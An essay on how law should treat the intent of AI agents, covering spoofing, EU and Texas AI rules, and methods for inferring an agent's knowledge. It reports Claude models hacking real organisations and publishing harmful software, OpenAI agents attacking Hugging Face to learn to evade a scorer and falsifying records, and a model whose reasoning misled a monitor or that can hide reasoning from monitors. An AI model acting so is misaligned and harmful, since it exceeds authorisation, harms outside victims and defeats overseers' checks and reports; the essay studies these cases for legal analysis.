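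Even on Thomson and Scanlon's view, the check would need information about the agent's intention whenever the agent makes a promise or an offer. An order on an exchange signals to other traders that somebody is willing to trade at that price. The decoy agent is not willing, so its orders mislead in the same way as the second borrower's promise. The case for offences like spoofing therefore does not depend on which side of the moral debate is right.

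### The case for objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) nevertheless propose removing intention from much of the law on AI. Their argument has roughly these steps.

1. Many laws make liability depend on the mental state of whoever causes a harm.
2. AI agents, at least the current ones, do not have intentions in the way that humans do.
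3. If liability depends on intention, the use of AI agents may therefore escape it.
4. People should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.
5. The main reason for requiring intention is to protect human liberty, and software has no liberty to protect.
6. The law should therefore either ascribe intentions to AI agents or apply objective standards of care to the people and organisations that design and use them.

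The law already applies objective standards to people. Tort law, the civil law of compensation, sometimes treats people as having intended a result whether or not they did, and negligence law compares their conduct with a reasonable person's. Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness of a human being, they would ask whether the people behind the program had acted reasonably. They would keep any stricter standard that already applies, such as strict liability or the high standard of care expected of a trustee.

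Ayres and Balkin illustrate this with defamation. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a senator's crimes, and the model invents a fraud conviction. Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule exists because people might otherwise keep quiet about public affairs for fear that an honest mistake would ruin them. If a court looked for actual malice in the model, they argue, it would find none and the senator would lose. But a program cannot be deterred from speaking by fear, so they see no reason to protect it with the rule.

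Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist. The court would ask whether its designers had chosen the training material carefully, tested for invented accusations, installed filters and kept them up to date. A warning to users would not excuse a careless design. Someone who publishes the model's answer would remain under the ordinary law of defamation, with some adjustments. If he had written his prompt to produce damaging claims about the senator, true or not, Ayres and Balkin would treat that as actual malice.

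The proposal suits this example because one can recognise the harm without knowing why the model produced it. People now falsely believe that the senator has been convicted of a crime. Engineers can measure how often the model invents convictions and compare the cost of a filter with the damage it would prevent, as the Hand formula requires.

The argument about liberty is weaker than it looks, because the threat of liability can deter the company that runs the model even if it cannot deter the model. A company that has to pay for careless falsehoods may program the model to refuse every question about politicians' criminal records, including questions with true and important answers. Ayres and Balkin do consider the readers who would lose this information, but they reply that courts do not protect a malicious speaker merely because somebody wants to hear the speech. This is true of malicious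 falsehoods, but a negligence rule also covers honest mistakes, which the actual malice rule tolerates so that public discussion can continue.

The second step depends on the words "in the way that humans do". The causal and behavioural definitions of intention do not require an agent to resemble a human, so a court that adopted one of them might find intent in a program. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when AI-generated conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI system a legal person. They draw on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in pursuing goals and developed their own strategies. If courts could apply such factors reliably, an intent requirement would no longer give AI agents immunity, and the third step would fail.

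The presumption about foreseeable consequences also goes further than the tort rule that Ayres and Balkin cite for it. That rule treats someone as having desired a result if he *knows* that it is substantially certain, so it still requires a mental state. English criminal law once came close to the broader presumption. In *DPP v Smith* (1960), a driver sped off with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman fell into the path of other traffic and died. The House of Lords restored the driver's murder conviction, reasoning that a reasonable person would have foreseen serious injury. Many lawyers thought this unjust, and in 1967 Parliament provided that a jury need not infer intention merely because a result was natural and probable.

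A presumption of intent determines which of a company's activities are lawful, even if, as Ayres and Balkin could answer, nobody proposes to imprison a program. If the law presumed that the quoting agent intended its foreseeable cancellations, honest market making would count as spoofing.

### Why some offences cannot lose their purpose

In 2021, Ashton had raised the same worry, that a company could reduce its liability by giving a job to a self-taught algorithm, or by pretending to. But he proposed the opposite remedy to Ayres and Balkin's, a definition of intent that courts could apply to algorithms. Without one, he argued, offences like spoofing would either disappear or cover a lot of ordinary business.

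Without the intent element, the Dodd-Frank definition of spoofing would cover every order on the exchange, because only the words "bidding or offering" would remain. But if the element stays and nobody can establish an algorithm's intent, prosecutors cannot prove that its orders are spoofing. The same applies to fraud. Ashton observes that society would not function well if every untrue statement could lead to a criminal charge.

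Ayres and Balkin's approach suggests a compromise. They mention a bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. It would have dropped the mental element from violations of securities law involving AI and imposed strict liability unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. A similar rule for futures trading could make the owner of a trading agent liable for its spoofing unless he had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

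But the owner would have to stop the agent from placing orders that it intends to cancel, since he can't be expected to stop it from placing or cancelling orders altogether. The engineer who designs his tests therefore still needs a definition of that intent. The rule sets an objective standard for the owner but keeps a mental element in the description of what the agent must not do. Defamation does not raise this difficulty, because the engineer can count false accusations without asking what the model was trying to achieve.

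A legislator can sometimes avoid the problem by targeting a harm that can be described without mentioning purpose. Suppose a supermarket buys milk at 90p a litre, and its pricing agent cuts the retail price from £1.20 to £1.00. The corner shop opposite pays £1.05 a litre and goes out of business. The supermarket may simply have been passing on its lower costs, or it may have planned to charge £1.50 once the shop closed.

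A ban on selling below cost would be easy to check, but it would allow this plan, since £1.00 is more than 90p. It would also forbid the supermarket to sell off milk for 50p on the last day before it spoils. Australia's competition law used to define predatory pricing by aims such as eliminating a competitor, and Ashton cites it as an example of an offence that requires a purpose. Since 2017, the law has instead forbidden firms with substantial market power to engage in conduct that has either the purpose or the likely effect of substantially lessening competition. A court can now condemn a pricing agent without establishing its aim. But the court then has to predict how the market would have developed, and economists may disagree about that as much as lawyers do about intentions.

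### From "in order to" to "the effect"

The European Union made a similar change while drafting its AI Act. The original proposal, the European Commission's *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), prohibited AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerable groups "in order to materially distort their behavior" in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm, according to Tech Policy Press's *European Commission proposes "first ever legal framework on AI"*.

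The final text of Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep its users talking. The chatbot learns to tell lonely people that their friends don't care about them. They talk to it for longer, stop seeing their friends, and some become seriously depressed. The company wanted long conversations and never thought about friendships. If the rule said "in order to", the company's lawyer could argue that nobody had used the technique for the purpose of distorting anyone's behaviour. The final wording also covers techniques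 that have this effect without that purpose, if the other conditions hold.

Those conditions now exclude many of the cases that a purpose requirement might have excluded. An honest advertisement changes what people buy, but it does not impair their ability to make an informed decision. A sales chatbot that falsely claims a £30 kettle is about to sell out may impair it, but the loss of £30 is hardly significant harm.

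The final text keeps the word "purposefully", and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret it objectively. A technique qualifies if someone designed it to undermine people's free choices or if it "objectively" aims to do so. Neither the company nor the system has to intend harm. The guidelines expressly include a system that learned to manipulate people from examples in its training data, or because human evaluators rated its manipulative answers more highly. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may interpret the word differently.

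The European Commission also makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider took appropriate measures against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. This exception brings back part of the question of intent that the drafters had removed. The companion chatbot's remarks about friends might be its means of prolonging conversations, or a by-product of a gloomy style that prolongs them for other reasons. Ashton and others developed their definitions of intent to distinguish means from by-products in self-taught systems.

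A later amendment applies an objective standard to providers of AI systems but judges deployers only by their purpose. From 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider, who puts a system on the market, violates the bans if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer, who uses the system, violates them only by using it for the purpose of generating such material, so generating it by accident is not a violation.

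This division resembles Ayres and Balkin's treatment of defamation, in which the designers of a language model owe reasonable care and the person who writes the prompt is responsible for his own intentions. It works less well when the user is itself an AI agent. Suppose a fashion company tells a marketing agent to produce swimwear advertisements, and the agent uses an image generator to undress a real model because such pictures attract more clicks. The company did not use the generator for that purpose. Unless a court attributes the agent's purpose to the company, the provider's safeguards are the only part of the ban that could have prevented the pictures.

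### Intent in the Texas statute

By contrast, most prohibitions in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, depend on what a developer or deployer intended. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, describe the law as prohibiting only a few intentional harms while expanding the state's powers to investigate.

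Section 552.052 forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims" to encourage suicide or other self-harm, violence or crime. If the companion chatbot discovered that talking about suicide kept people online, and encouraged a user to attempt suicide, the company would probably not have violated this section, because the company did not aim to encourage it. The user's family cannot sue under the chapter. They might still have a claim under other law, and Gervais and Nay apply their factors to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider.

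Two other sections require a "sole intent". One forbids developing or deploying a system with the sole intent of impairing constitutional rights, and the other forbids developing or distributing a system with the sole intent of producing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Read literally, this requirement would protect anyone who had a second aim. A developer who built an image generator to make both unlawful deepfakes and holiday cards could argue that neither was his sole intent. Under the *Model Penal Code*, by contrast, a person can act purposely with respect to several results at once.

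The section on discrimination requires an intent to discriminate unlawfully and states that a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, does not by itself prove that intent. Suppose a hiring program invites 30 per cent of male applicants and 18 per cent of female applicants to an interview. Although the women lose the same interviews either way, the employer has violated the section if he told the developer to keep women out, but not if the program picked up the pattern from past hiring decisions and he never noticed.

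A rule against the disparity itself would protect these women, but it would also catch employers with good reasons for it. The job might require a crane operator's licence that fewer women in the area hold. Legislators who use an effects test for discrimination therefore usually let employers justify the difference, and a court then has to decide whether the licence is necessary. That question is about the job, not the program's inner workings, so it is easier to settle with public evidence.

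The Texas Legislature gave the attorney general a way to investigate intent. After a complaint, he can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, outputs, known limitations and safeguards. But he cannot sue a company that remedies the violation within sixty days of his notice, and a court must presume that the company took reasonable care unless he proves otherwise. The presumption is odd because none of the chapter's prohibitions mentions reasonable care. The statute also protects defendants who discover a violation through their own testing, which gives them a reason to look for problems.

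The penalties partly reflect these differences in scope. In Texas, a violation that cannot be remedied carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. In the European Union, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The European rule covers more accidental manipulation and carries a much larger maximum fine, which may be why the European Commission says that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly.

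### Which cases each rule gets wrong

The two trading agents with identical logs make it easy to compare what each type of rule would do. In the table, the right answer is the one the Dodd-Frank definition gives when applied to the agent itself.

| What the rule tests | Whom it wrongly catches | Whom it wrongly misses |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's purpose | Nobody in these examples | An agent that learns to place decoys for an owner who wants only profit |
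| Intent presumed from foreseeable results | The quoting agent, whose cancellations anyone could foresee | An agent with a method of spoofing so new that nobody could have foreseen it |
| An effect on the price | The quoting agent, if its large offers happen to lower the price | A decoy agent whose offers fail to lower the price |
| A limit of 95 per cent on cancelled orders | The quoting agent, which cancels 96 per cent | A decoy agent that divides its purchases into smaller orders |
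| Cancelled orders, unless the owner took reasonable steps against spoofing | The quoting agent, if its owner skipped the tests | A decoy agent that passed every reasonable test |

The limit on cancellations is the easiest of these rules to check, but also the easiest to evade. The decoy agent bought its twenty contracts in four orders of five. If it bought them in twenty orders of one, it would place 116 orders and cancel the same 96, or 83 per cent. It would then comply with the limit while misleading the market just as much. An agent trained under such a rule could discover this tactic on its own.

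The rule about the owner's purpose fails here only by missing agents that devise their own strategies, but this will happen more often as more firms use such agents. A lawmaker who considers it worse to miss these agents than to restrict legitimate ones might prefer a rule about effects, but would have to add conditions to protect ordinary trading, since large legitimate orders move prices every day.

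Her choice should also depend on what happens to those the rule catches. An exchange could pause any agent for a minute once it had cancelled 95 per cent of its orders. The quoting agent would lose some business and traders would have slightly fewer offers, but nobody would have to decide whether the agent had done anything wrong. Coscia, however, went to prison, and a rule that imposed that penalty for exceeding the same limit would punish honest market makers for ordinary trading.

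## Finding out what an AI agent knew or intended

At the murder trial that led to *R v Moloney* (1985), the judge told the jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see what he had intended. They had to infer it from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Ashton says that investigators can do more with software. They can inspect the inner workings of some algorithms, and they can put an opaque one back into the same situation in a simulator and watch how it responds, much as air accident investigators re-create a crash.

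Investigators had to try these methods in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. They also had a third kind of evidence, the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

### Replaying a collision with the facts changed

Suppose an automated car hits a pedestrian on an icy road, beside a parked truck that hid her from view. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a way to measure how much the car's driving resembled an attempt to hit her. They model the street as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states, the actions available to the car, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. From any state, a program can then calculate three probabilities of a collision: P for the car's actual software,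 P_max for a driver doing everything possible to cause a collision, and P_min for one doing everything possible to avoid it. These give two measures:

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

scope of agency = P_max − P_min.

If the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1, the intention quotient is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the scope of agency is 0.8. The car is driving much more like someone trying to hit the pedestrian than someone trying to avoid her, and its choices greatly affect whether it hits her.

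Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat an intention quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it, as long as the scope of agency averages at least 0.5. In the recorded collision, the first agent they tested had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18, so they could not draw a conclusion. Their program then generated similar scenarios by varying the ice, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck blocked the view.

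| Agent | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The recorded collision alone could not reliably distinguish these three agents.

A high quotient still doesn't distinguish purpose from indifference. A delivery program that ignores pedestrians might hit them almost as often as one that tries to hit them. An investigator could tell the two apart by moving the pedestrian to a side street, since only the second program would follow her.

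The method can also miss a real intention. A marksman a mile from his target might have a one in a hundred chance of hitting it with his best shot. If he takes that shot, his quotient is 1, but his scope of agency is only 0.01. *Towards Responsible AI* uses the same two measures and also treats so little influence as insufficient evidence. In law, however, the marksman has direct intent.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal what the agent believed. The model of the street represents the facts as the investigators understand them. If the car's camera registered the pedestrian as a shadow, the car's failure to brake might look purposeful. The method also requires an accurate model of everything relevant to the collision, and a way to translate a neural network into a table of states and actions.

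### Replaying Claude's decisions

A language model's work is easier to replay than a person's in one respect, because an investigator can cut off the transcript at any point, change a fact in it, and have the model continue from there many times.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three of the company's Claude models attacked real organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target's computers and had told them that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic wrote that the models had acted under a false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. If a person had acted under that belief, it might be a mistake of fact.

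In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It had since replayed the three incidents with edited transcripts, and the results for two of the models were quite different.

| Model | Change to the transcript | How often it acted against the real target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
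| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Evidence that the systems were real | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Evidence that the systems were simulated | About 45% |

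Opus 4.7 had already described its target as a real company, so further evidence that the company was real made no difference. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked, the model answered 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised. If it made a mistake of fact, the mistake was therefore about permission. The mistake was also easy to correct, because when Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. In reruns of key moments, it raised ownership or permission unprompted only 1.5 per cent of the time. A person who behaved like this would struggle to show that they had taken reasonable care.

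Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. Anthropic replayed the episode, adding evidence that the systems were real just before the point where the model had committed to this plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it was no less likely to go ahead. If the model had been relying on the belief that nothing was real, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious.

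When Anthropic inserted a line identifying the system as live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by the original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. An agent that continues when it thinks the victims may be real, and stops when it is sure, fits the legal definition of recklessness better than that of knowledge. Anthropic also calls the behaviour "recklessness", but it means a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, whereas the *Model Penal Code* also requires awareness of the risk.

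The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. In July, Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic later replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. With a fictitious company name, it never stopped. Evidence that the company was real did make a difference, but the original transcript alone made the model look far more careful than it was.

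These experiments also have weaknesses. A replay that starts halfway through a transcript includes the harmful steps the model has already taken, and these seem to affect what it does next. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came at the end of the transcript, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. In the longer replays, another Claude model also had to make up the outside systems' responses.

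A replay is a particularly awkward way to test whether an agent believes it is in a simulation. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested two newer models in it. The newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, the test cannot show what they would do to a real company.

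### What agents write about their reasons

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. This can be used as evidence of what an agent knew or intended. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, it was written at the time, but it may leave out the agent's real reasons or include excuses.

To check Mythos 5's reasoning about its environment, Anthropic showed each response the model had received from an outside system to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently in the middle of the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It found no sign that Mythos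 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero, even though the model had received more evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read, and in 13 per cent otherwise.

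In one of these exchanges, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5 per cent. Asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. The difference could matter in court because a person who accepts a 5 per cent chance of attacking a stranger's computer may well be reckless. But it is unclear whether either answer describes what the model had estimated before anyone asked. Anthropic found that the wording of its questions affected the answers, and a question about harm may prompt a model to consider a risk it had ignored.

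Written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. An automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 transcript flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

### The motive for the Hugging Face intrusion

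In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible because of faults in the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff to OpenAI to investigate, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) infers that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

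Many of the agents were confident their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for legitimate solutions. They had found a way to produce the answer the scorer expected, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained it legitimately, and they hoped to learn how to get past this check. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have submitted the answer and passed.

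The attack would be hard to explain from the facts about the scorer alone, because the agents already had what they needed. Their false belief explains why they attacked, but the intrusion was still intentional because they chose it as a means, just as Smith bribed a mayor as a means of exposing corruption. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their tasks, but joined in because they thought the research on cheating would be useful and were inclined to help the other agents. One agent refused to take part, reasoning that the activity was malicious, according to an extract from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong.

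METR could not test its explanation by replaying the attack, because it had no access to the main model involved. With access, it could have told some agents that the scorer looked only at the final answer, and checked whether they lost interest in Hugging Face. There was also so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The records were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified the record of some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small tests, though it could not rule out that it had missed others. When the agents reasoned about falsifying records, they always wrote about fooling the scorer and never about fooling people. They also seemed uninterested in disguising this reasoning, which makes their stated motive more credible than if they had expected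 someone to read their reasoning.

### Reasoning that reveals less

Inferences like METR's depend on agents writing down their reasons. A mid-2025 paper, whose co-authors included several OpenAI researchers, called monitoring chains of thought valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI later found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. This helps investigators, because a model that cannot control its chain of thought will find it harder to leave a plan out of it.

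OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems better able to control its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports this improvement, and also that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Forkast reports that the score on OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. The evidence that Astra can evade OpenAI's monitors comes largely from tests in which the company told it to do so. But *monitorability*, the extent to which the chain of thought reveals misbehaviour, also fell in OpenAI's standard tests, according to a passage from the company's documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

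OpenAI adds that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring for users, but it doesn't help an investigator who has to decide what Astra knew on the occasion when something went wrong. Suppose she begins with even odds that an agent broke a rule knowingly. If knowing violators admit it in their reasoning 90 per cent of the time, and innocent agents never do, a transcript without an admission reduces the probability of a knowing violation to 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. If only 40 per cent admit it, the same transcript leaves the probability at 0.6/1.6, or about 38 per cent. (These rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for Astra.)

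Future models may put even less of their reasoning into words. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times before producing a word. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

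An investigator who doubts what a model writes can examine its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. One method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier, on activations recorded while the model reads statements known to be true or false. If the probe later classifies the model's activations as "false" while the model is telling a customer that a car has had one owner, the model may know that this is false. Fraud requires roughly this mismatch between what someone says and what they know.

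A probe can easily learn the wrong distinction. If most of the true statements in its training set are also familiar, it may detect familiarity rather than truth. It would then label a popular misconception as true, and might be of little use to an investigator asking about an obscure fact, such as the history of one car.

For the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic used two other tools. A *natural language autoencoder* generates a paragraph that describes an activation in ordinary words. The *template lens* measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. In 234 of its actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. In sentences where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the template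 lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in a control sample.

Anthropic regards these results as weak evidence that Mythos 5 had unexpressed doubts. The autoencoder can make things up, and the template lens only scores single words. The 19 per cent would also be easier to interpret if one knew how often the autoencoder reports a real environment when the model is in a simulation.

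Even a perfect reading of the activations might not settle what the model believed. A model has to represent the possibility that a website is real even to conclude that it isn't, so finding that representation doesn't show that the model believed the website was real. The investigator would also have to show that the representation guides what the model does. In the replays, stronger evidence that the situation was real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

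The same tools produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" for some of Mythos 5's answers to questions about harm. These descriptions may only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards. They sound like an admission of bad faith, but a short description of a rationalisation can look very similar to one of an honest argument for the same conclusion.

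### Whether there is a belief to find

Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to look for a belief in this way. Daniel Dennett argued that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is a strategy for predicting its behaviour, which he called the *intentional stance*. For example, saying that a chess program wants to protect its queen is useful because it predicts the program's moves. On his view, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs in the only sense that matters. Jerry Fodor thought that a belief had to be an internal representation that helps to cause behaviour, so a system could act as if it believed something without believing it.

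A language model may also express beliefs without holding them, because it learns from text by people who do have beliefs. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. Mythos 5 really did publish the software, but when it wrote that it was in a simulated environment, it may have been continuing the story of a hacker in a simulation, much as an actor can announce that the castle is under attack without believing it.

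These views give similar answers when an agent's words, actions and internal states agree, but those of Mythos 5 did not. A follower of Fodor would expect better tools to show whether it really believed its victims were simulated. A follower of Dennett could reply that there may be no further fact to discover, because no single belief predicts both what it wrote and what it did. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

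A court does not need a theory of belief to make a finding. Juries already decide what people believed, including people who deceive themselves. But if Dennett is right, the question of what an agent "knew" may have no correct answer in a case like this one, and a court applying a statute that depends on it would have to choose which evidence counts most. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only to find incomplete evidence of intentional behaviour, for the related reason that their method relies on a model of the agent's knowledge that the investigators supply.

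The difficulty is greater for agents that learn by trial and error without any model of the world. Suppose a trading agent of this kind has stored only one thing about placing a large offer, an estimate that doing so is worth £3. It could have learned the same estimate because its offers often led to profitable sales, as the quoting agent's do, or because they lowered the price before it cancelled them, as the decoy agent's do.

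Replaying the situation may not help either. Suppose an investigator changes the simulated market so that somebody immediately accepts every large offer. A language model that read about the change could respond to it right away. The trading agent has only its old estimates, so if its learning has been switched off, it will keep placing the offers even if it learned to use them as decoys. The test would then wrongly suggest that it was willing to sell. The investigator could let a copy of the agent learn in the altered market until it stopped placing the offers, but by then its estimates would differ from those of the agent she was investigating.

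## Whose mental state counts when an AI agent acts

Suppose investigators could read the decoy agent's intentions reliably, and found that it had placed its large offers intending to cancel them. Suppose also that its owner had asked only for profit and had never heard of decoy offers, and that the engineer who trained it knew that trading agents sometimes learn to spoof, but not that this one had. A court would still have to decide whose intention mattered, the agent's, the owner's or the engineer's.

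Anyone who writes a compliance check has to make the same decision. The norm against knowingly giving penicillin to an allergic patient had a single operator K, because only the robot's knowledge was in question. With several parties, the forbidden combination becomes

*give* ∧ Kₓ *allergic*,

where *x* is the party whose knowledge counts. Suppose a nurse who has not read the patient's record tells the robot to give her penicillin. The robot reads the record, which shows the allergy, and gives the drug anyway.

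| Whose knowledge the check tests | What that party knows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's | This patient is allergic | Violates |
| The nurse's | The patient needs an antibiotic | Complies |
| The developer's | The robot ignores about one recorded allergy in a thousand | Complies |
| The hospital's | A clerk entered this patient's allergy last year | Depends on whether the clerk's knowledge counts as the hospital's |

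The injection and the log are the same in every row, so the norm is incomplete until somebody specifies *x*.

### Why there may be no offender

If a human nurse had read the record and given the injection, a court could convict her, because she did the act and had the knowledge. In criminal cases, courts generally look for one person who meets both conditions. An AI agent may meet both, but it is not a person whom a court can convict, and the people around it may lack the required state of mind.

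A legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a struggling hospital uses an agent to bill the government and tells it to maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months the agent concludes that the hospital needs more money to survive, and starts assigning billing codes for more expensive treatment. American law punishes health care fraud with up to ten years in prison, but only if the offender acts "knowingly and willfully". Nobody at the hospital knew about the codes, so the staff were negligent at worst.

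In the second example, a trading firm's agent has learned the law from a version of the US Code that predates the ban on spoofing. It concludes that spoofing is legal and does a great deal of it. The agent knows what it is doing but not that it is breaking the law. This would usually satisfy a statute that requires knowledge, but not one that requires wilfulness, which American courts generally read as requiring awareness that the conduct is unlawful. So even a court that treated the agent's state of mind as the firm's would have to check which of the two the statute requires.

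One way the law holds a person responsible for what another did is to convict them as an accomplice, for helping or encouraging someone else to commit a crime. But someone must have committed the crime. If the billing agent is not a person, it cannot commit fraud, and the managers who deployed it have no primary offender to assist. Treating the agent as an offender would still not be enough to convict the managers, because an accomplice ordinarily has to intend to help with the crime, and they did not know there was one.

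A different rule covers people who act through someone innocent. If a man kills someone by sending a poisoned cake with an unsuspecting courier, he is guilty of murder and the courier is innocent. The *Model Penal Code* applies this rule when someone with the culpability required for an offence causes an "innocent or irresponsible person" to carry it out. A manager who told the agent to inflate the bills would be guilty of fraud on the same principle, because using a program is no more of an excuse than using a courier. But the rule attributes only the conduct to the manager. He must have the required mental state himself, and in the commentary's example he does not.

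Employers also pay compensation for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer was not at fault. American courts seldom extend this *vicarious liability* to crimes that carry imprisonment, because the Constitution's guarantee of due process generally requires some personal blame. A company can be guilty of a crime through an employee, but according to a decision quoted in the Mondaq commentary, this "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". No employee of the hospital or the trading firm had wrongful intent.

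### Intent, knowledge and recklessness in US computer-crime law

The principal offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American statute against hacking, require different combinations of act and mental state, so much depends on the wording of each offence.

| Provision | Conduct and result | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtaining information | Intent as to the access |
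| § 1030(a)(4) | Gaining something of value by unauthorised access, as part of a fraud | Knowledge, and intent to defraud |
| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Transmitting a program, code or command that damages a computer | Knowledge as to the transmission, and intent as to the damage |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intent as to the access, and recklessness as to the damage |
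| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intent as to the access, and nothing further as to the damage and loss |

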